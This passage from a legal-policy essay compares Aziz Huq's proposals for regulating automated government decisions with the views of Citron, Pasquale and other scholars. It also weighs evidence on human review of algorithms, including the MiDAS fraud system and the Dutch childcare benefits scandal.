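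By 2021, however, Huq was putting more emphasis on regulation. He ends the Psyche essay by calling for regulation "rather than litigation", although he had treated the two as complements in the Cornell article. He may have been simplifying for general readers, but the choice matters because, if only an auditor or ombudsman can start a case, the people affected cannot enforce the right when that official does nothing.

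A court would also have to decide how many errors are too many. It could start by comparing the tool with the best available technology, but even the best available fraud detector may be bad. Huq asks whether any affordable system could catch most fraud without accusing many honest people. If none exists, the standard should require the agency to show that using the tool is better than not using it.

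### Personal data as a public trust (2021)

Huq next turned to the data that companies and governments use to build their tools. *The Public Trust in Data* (Huq, 2021) argued that firms profit from personal data while society suffers lost privacy, economic exploitation and damage to democracy. Huq already doubted that individual consent could protect people, so he proposed a public trust that would put the data under collective control instead of leaving each person to bargain separately.

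American law has long used public trusts to manage property that people hold in common, such as navigable waters. The government looks after the resource for the public's benefit and cannot treat it as its own. Huq thinks personal data is similar enough for the same approach to work, and he points to cities in the United States, Europe and Canada that have tried limited versions.

The trust proposal extended Huq's approach from government decisions to the wider data economy and gave public bodies more responsibility. Huq wants the trust to reduce the harm that companies do while "preventing abusive state action". The second aim may be harder to achieve, because a city that held records of its residents' movements would have an obvious use for them in policing. The trust would need firm limits on what the city could do with the data, and someone outside the city government to enforce them.

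### Policy before rights (2022)

Huq gave rights a smaller part in an essay he wrote with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends that governments regulate "AI systems", by which Cuéllar and Huq mean the software together with the institution that uses it. MiDAS shows why the institution matters. Until the pandemic, Michigan's agency had only 12 people to resolve fraud allegations. Even if officials had described the software's findings as provisional, most claimants would have had little chance of changing them. (The essay says that MiDAS falsely accused 40,000 people, but that is roughly the number of claims it flagged. The 85 percent figure implies about 34,000 false accusations.)

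Cuéllar and Huq define a policy as a commitment to a goal or course of action, and a right as a claim that one person can make against another in court. They prefer to start with policy because a change to the software affects everyone it judges. In the invented example, cutting the mistaken flags in group A from 100 to 25 made the tool miss 225 more future reoffenders, and a lawsuit between one defendant and the state might never consider those additional misses.

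They also think a rights claim can miss what is most objectionable about a system. A legal challenge to MiDAS succeeded on due process grounds, but in their view it did not address the governor's larger policy of shrinking the welfare state. That is a fair criticism of the lawsuit's reach, but the lawsuit did succeed against a system that the state's own officials had built and defended, which suggests that rights can be useful when policy goes wrong.

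The contrast between policy and rights depends heavily on how the two are defined. If a right always concerns two parties, it will seem unsuitable for a system that affects thousands. But Huq's own right to a well-calibrated machine decision concerns the whole system, and a class action can enforce it for everyone affected. In their essay, Cuéllar and Huq accept that rights remain useful, so Huq has changed his priorities without withdrawing his earlier proposal.

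Their practical proposals concern what a system does to people. The law could require agencies to publish a system's effects and test them against common benchmarks, and governments could make this a condition of buying or certifying software. Regulators would also examine whether a system strengthens or weakens existing hierarchies, a return to the 2019 concern with stratification. For social media, Cuéllar and Huq suggest penalizing a platform when misinformation or hate speech exceeds a set level, so that the law can address the overall problem without punishing particular users.

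Cuéllar and Huq reject a single AI regulator because the technology has too many uses and power in the United States is too widely divided. Courts, agencies and state governments would each have to regulate the systems within their reach, but many of them lack the necessary experts and face heavy lobbying from technology companies. Cuéllar and Huq also admit that there is no common measure of how much inaccuracy or racial imbalance is unacceptable. A court enforcing Huq's right would face the same problem, though regulators could at least set a standard in advance.

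Public pressure has a larger role here than in Huq's earlier proposals. Cuéllar and Huq want people to understand the political choices built into software and to organise against the ones they oppose. They cite a letter in which some 1,400 mathematicians urged colleagues to boycott companies that sell predictive policing tools. Such campaigns can make officials pay attention, but welfare claimants have much less influence over a software company than the specialists it depends on.

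### How far Huq trusts the state

Each of these proposals depends on public institutions. Cuéllar and Huq acknowledge that the added technical capacity a state needs to regulate AI also makes it better able to watch and control people. China, for example, uses facial recognition and automated censorship to suppress dissent. The danger is smaller where the state already obeys clear public laws when it acquires the technology. They "leave the reader to decide" how far the United States meets that condition.

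The essay dates from January 2022, so it cannot show whether later events in American government have changed Huq's trust in the state. His later article on property law, *Property against Legality*, expresses less confidence in the courts. It criticises a 2021 Supreme Court decision for making the law less predictable and recommends more scepticism about courts as a source of legality. The article is not about AI, but the same doubt affects his 2020 proposal, because judges would have to decide when the government's software is bad enough to break the law.

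## Where Citron, Pasquale and others disagree, and what the evidence shows

Neither Citron nor Pasquale appears to have published a direct reply to Huq. Most of their main works on the subject predate his 2020 article, and Pasquale's *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) defends human decision-makers without discussing Huq's article. Their disagreement with Huq can be seen only by comparing their work with his, and on several points Citron is closer to Huq than to Pasquale.

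### Citron on hidden rules, hearings and testing

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) is about a different kind of software from the kind Huq discusses. American states had hired contractors to translate benefits law into code. Programmers wrote the rules by hand, and the computer applied them to each claim. Colorado's system, CBMS, broke federal and state law by imposing income and asset limits on breast cancer patients in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also included a question asking food stamp applicants whether they were beggars.

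Citron argued that the programmers had in effect made new law. An agency normally has to publish a rule change and take public comments, but the public could not see the rules in the code. Hearings did little to correct them, because CBMS kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision and hearing officers tended to assume the computer was right.

Citron's first remedy was an audit trail, a record of who entered each fact and which rule the system applied at each step. Agencies would also train hearing officers to recognise automation bias and require them to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer.

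Citron also wanted courts to count the benefit to everyone affected when they decide what procedure a person is due. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child loses $5,000 of Medicaid cover. An expert would charge $50,000 to examine the software and has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault. The expected benefit to the child is $500, so a court would refuse to require the examination. But if the same fault would deprive 2,000 children of the same amount, the expected benefit is $1 million. Huq tends to treat individual review as competing with repairs to the system, whereas the hearings Citron proposed could start those repairs.

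The other half of Citron's programme resembles Huq's. Vendors would publish their source code, and independent policy experts would write test cases for the software to pass before launch and after every change in policy. She accepted that testing is cheaper, and arguably more precise, than finding faults one case at a time. She also preferred automation to human discretion where consistency matters most, but not where people may raise circumstances that programmers cannot anticipate.

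Machine learning can make decisions harder to explain. An audit trail can identify the human-written rule that caused someone to lose a benefit, but a list of the votes of several thousand decision trees would explain little. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, suggested a more useful way to explain credit scores, by letting people test hypothetical changes. Before taking out an expensive payday loan to pay a bill that is 30 days overdue, a borrower could find out whether leaving it unpaid for another month would lower their score by 5 points or 100.

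Citron and Pasquale also proposed that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, inspect the data and code and test them for bias. Scoring systems used in employment, insurance and health care would need licences and audits. Lenders might object that borrowers would learn to manipulate their scores. Citron and Pasquale replied that the facts behind a credit score are hard to fake, and that regulators could examine a secret formula in confidence. The first reply is weaker for systems that detect welfare fraud, because a dishonest claimant could keep changing the answers on a practice form until the warning disappeared.

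Calo and Citron (2021) later raised a broader objection in *The Automated Administrative State*. They argue that agencies have power partly because they have expertise and can adapt, so an agency that gives up its judgment to software weakens the case for its own authority. They would still let agencies adopt tools that strengthen those qualities. Their position is compatible with much of Huq's programme, but it requires an agency to show more than a lower error rate.

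### Pasquale on responsibility and reasons

Pasquale (2019) makes a deeper objection in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, arguing that the rule of law requires more than clear rules and consistent results. A responsible person must also explain how the law applies to the case, in language that other people can understand and dispute, and allow others to review that explanation. On this view, a program could apply every rule correctly and still not satisfy the rule of law.

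The article is mainly about civil legal practice. Pasquale accepts many uses of software, including a chatbot that issues fishing licences, but in harder work he wants technology to assist professionals, not replace them. He cites a study in which judges granted parole more often after a food break, and he thinks judges should use this finding to guard against the effects of their own hunger. Huq would want to know whether judges warned in this way made fewer mistakes than a machine.

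Pasquale also points to American disability benefits, where officials introduced a grid of preset factors but discretion soon returned because claimants' circumstances varied so much. This shows that officials found the grid too rigid, but not that their exceptions were right. Huq sees the same problem in sentencing and probation.

In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), Pasquale extended the argument to other professions. His first law is that robots and AI should complement professionals instead of replacing them. "Humanizing Automation", a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, contrasts this with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 that medical schools stop training radiologists. A program may spot tumours better than a doctor but still be unable to do the rest of the doctor's job. Similarly, a program could do part of a benefits officer's job but not all of it, although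 an agency might then need far fewer officers.

Some of Pasquale's technical claims are now outdated. In 2019 he stressed how hard it was to reduce lawyers' knowledge to rules that a machine could apply, but language models now draft benefit rulings without anyone writing out such rules. His argument about responsibility still holds, because a model is not accountable for the reasons it writes, even when they are good. He returned to this point in a 2025 essay for AUSPUBLAW, defending reason-giving as a way for officials to account for their actions. He allows exceptions for simple cases, such as a driver caught on camera running a red light.

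Like Huq, Pasquale traces a machine's results back to the people who design it, but he also wants particular people to explain its judgments. An official who could explain only why an agency chose a fraud detector would satisfy much of Huq's account but probably not Pasquale's.

### Other positions on the right

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Huq that the law should seek better decisions whether people or machines make them, with possible exceptions for fundamental value choices and one-of-a-kind cases. He expects that people may one day demand the right to have a machine decide.

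Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose giving Americans an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to rules for whole systems. The law could spell out the steps of a challenge or set a general standard, and it could guarantee only a procedure or substantive rights as well. Their proposal therefore does not depend on human judgment being generally better.

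Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the inference that machines should decide because people are biased and inconsistent. They argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way and rely too heavily on what can be counted. In their view, moral and emotional judgment can cause serious mistakes but also has virtues that are left out when people are compared with machines. This is a fair challenge to Huq if the error rates he uses omit something that matters. But Solove and Matsumi also say that people often review algorithms badly, so their paper gives little support to a simple right to human review.

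Adams-Prassl, who concluded that the European right has failed, would instead protect human agency by involving people before a system operates and after it decides, and by having people supervise it. Prior involvement and supervision fit easily with Huq's approach. Involvement after the decision could bring back individual review, depending on what the reviewer may change.

### Whether human review reduces error

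The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

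Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they were right 69 percent of the time. In another, on identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. People who are good at a task seem better able to tell when the AI is wrong.

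This evidence supports Huq for tasks where the machine is clearly more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so human reviewers may now make results worse in more tasks. But the average result comes from many kinds of work, most of them unlike a benefits appeal.

An experiment in a real court gives a less favourable picture of machines. Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, studied almost 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided whether to require cash bail, a payment that a defendant must make to be released. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a risk tool's scores and recommendation.

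In the trial, seeing the tool's recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the tool automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made with or without it. The tool also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. The tool was a simple points system, and a better one might have made more accurate decisions than the judge. Even so, the trial weakens the general presumption that a bail algorithm is more accurate than a judge, and an agency would need to test its own tool against its own officials.

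Both studies, like the research on probation officers, mostly concern people who see a machine's advice while making a decision. An appeal is different because the claimant can present facts the machine never had.

Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that an organisation that employed enough people to review every decision properly would not need the machine. This is a good objection to reviewing every decision, but it has less force against appeals, which may involve only a small share of cases, or against using a machine to prepare a file.

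### Whether individual challenges expose faults in the system

In a lecture also called *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale warned that without appeals and explanations, people may never discover unfair algorithmic decisions. Huq would answer that an audit can find them sooner. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal partly supports both views.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents part of the cost of childcare and pursued suspected fraud harshly. Parents who could not prove they had paid all of their own share could have to repay a whole year's benefit, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used software trained on past cases to score applications for risk. Amnesty International (2021) reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that the software treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications, but the authority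 did not tell them why the software had selected those families.

The scandal emerged from the treatment of families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 the authority suspected the agency of fraud and stopped benefits to about 300 families. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of the parents, challenged the decisions and began to see a pattern across their cases. In 2017 the National Ombudsman concluded in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* that the authority had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families. The Ombudsman called for compensation, but the families did not receive it then.

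Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws uncovered more details. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), and the government resigned the following month.

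Individual challenges were therefore essential to the discovery, but they were a poor remedy. The country's highest administrative court upheld the practice of reclaiming the full benefit for years, until October 2019. Even the Ombudsman, the kind of official Huq would rely on, could not make the authority pay. This suggests that such officials need the power to order repairs, not just recommend them.

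The case is also weaker evidence about algorithms than many accounts suggest. Officials acted against the Eindhoven families because they suspected the families' childminding agency, and the ruinous repayments came from the authorities' reading of the law. An independent auditor could have found nationality among the software's risk factors as early as 2013. But an audit limited to the software's accuracy could have missed the harshness of the repayments, because flagging a family with a missing receipt might have counted as correct.

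Citron also pointed out that some benefits systems made people choose from a fixed list of answers and kept no record of anything else they tried to say. An auditor who compared the decisions with the stored data might find no mistakes, even though the data left out the fact that mattered. A claimant could point out the omission at once. Auditors can therefore use appeals and complaints to decide where to look, provided the agency keeps them and someone studies them together.

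### Whether a hearing has value apart from its result

*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* sets out four things the state owes people in all but trivial or routine cases: a chance to explain their case, a judgment by a human, an explanation, and an appeal. Pasquale acknowledges that, as far as he can tell, no highest court has decided whether a human must provide them. He infers the requirement from past cases in which people judged other people. That is weak evidence, since the judges in those cases had no machine alternative to consider.

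His moral argument is stronger. He draws on the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that in a democracy the person who judges should also be someone whom others could judge. Unlike a machine, an official who cuts off a family's income can understand what hunger or shame is like and could in principle face the same process. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think having such a person decide is valuable even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate.

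A well-paid official may never face a welfare hearing and may show little understanding of people who do. But the argument is about equal standing under the law, so, like T.R.S. Allan's view of legitimacy, it does not depend on error rates.

Pasquale tests the idea by imagining a state that pays disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine monitor their social media and end their benefits without appeal. If a hearing is only a private advantage, claimants should be free to sell it. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to enforce the deal, partly because people in urgent need may not be able to consider what they are giving up. The deal would also harm other claimants, because once most people had accepted, officials might suspect that anyone who refused had something to hide.

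This is a good reason to reject that offer, but it does not rule out every faster process. Someone who has waited years for disability benefits might reasonably welcome a machine that could approve the claim immediately. An agency could let the machine approve clear cases and send every proposed refusal to an official. Nobody would have to give up a hearing, but the agency would still need to check for wrongful approvals.

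Evidence about what people want is mixed. The Regulatory Review mentions eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who used it were more likely to return than customers who had never had a dispute. But they may have used eBay more to begin with, and they could shop elsewhere, whereas most benefit claimants can't take their claim to another agency.

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, cites a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered automated decisions less legitimate. The difference disappeared when the process included human oversight, and also when people received notice. Some of what people value in a human process may therefore be openness, which a machine process could also provide. Neither finding settles Pasquale's moral claim, because whether people accept a process doesn't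 determine whether it is fair.

A hearing also needs an official who has time to listen. Pasquale contrasts two immigration cases. An American court accepted a system in which a member of an appeals board decided more than 50 cases in a day, at about ten minutes each. An Australian judge ruled that 43 minutes was too little for a minister to consider two cases with more than 700 pages of material. Pasquale prefers the Australian approach, and concedes that it becomes hard to justify keeping human officials who barely think about their decisions.
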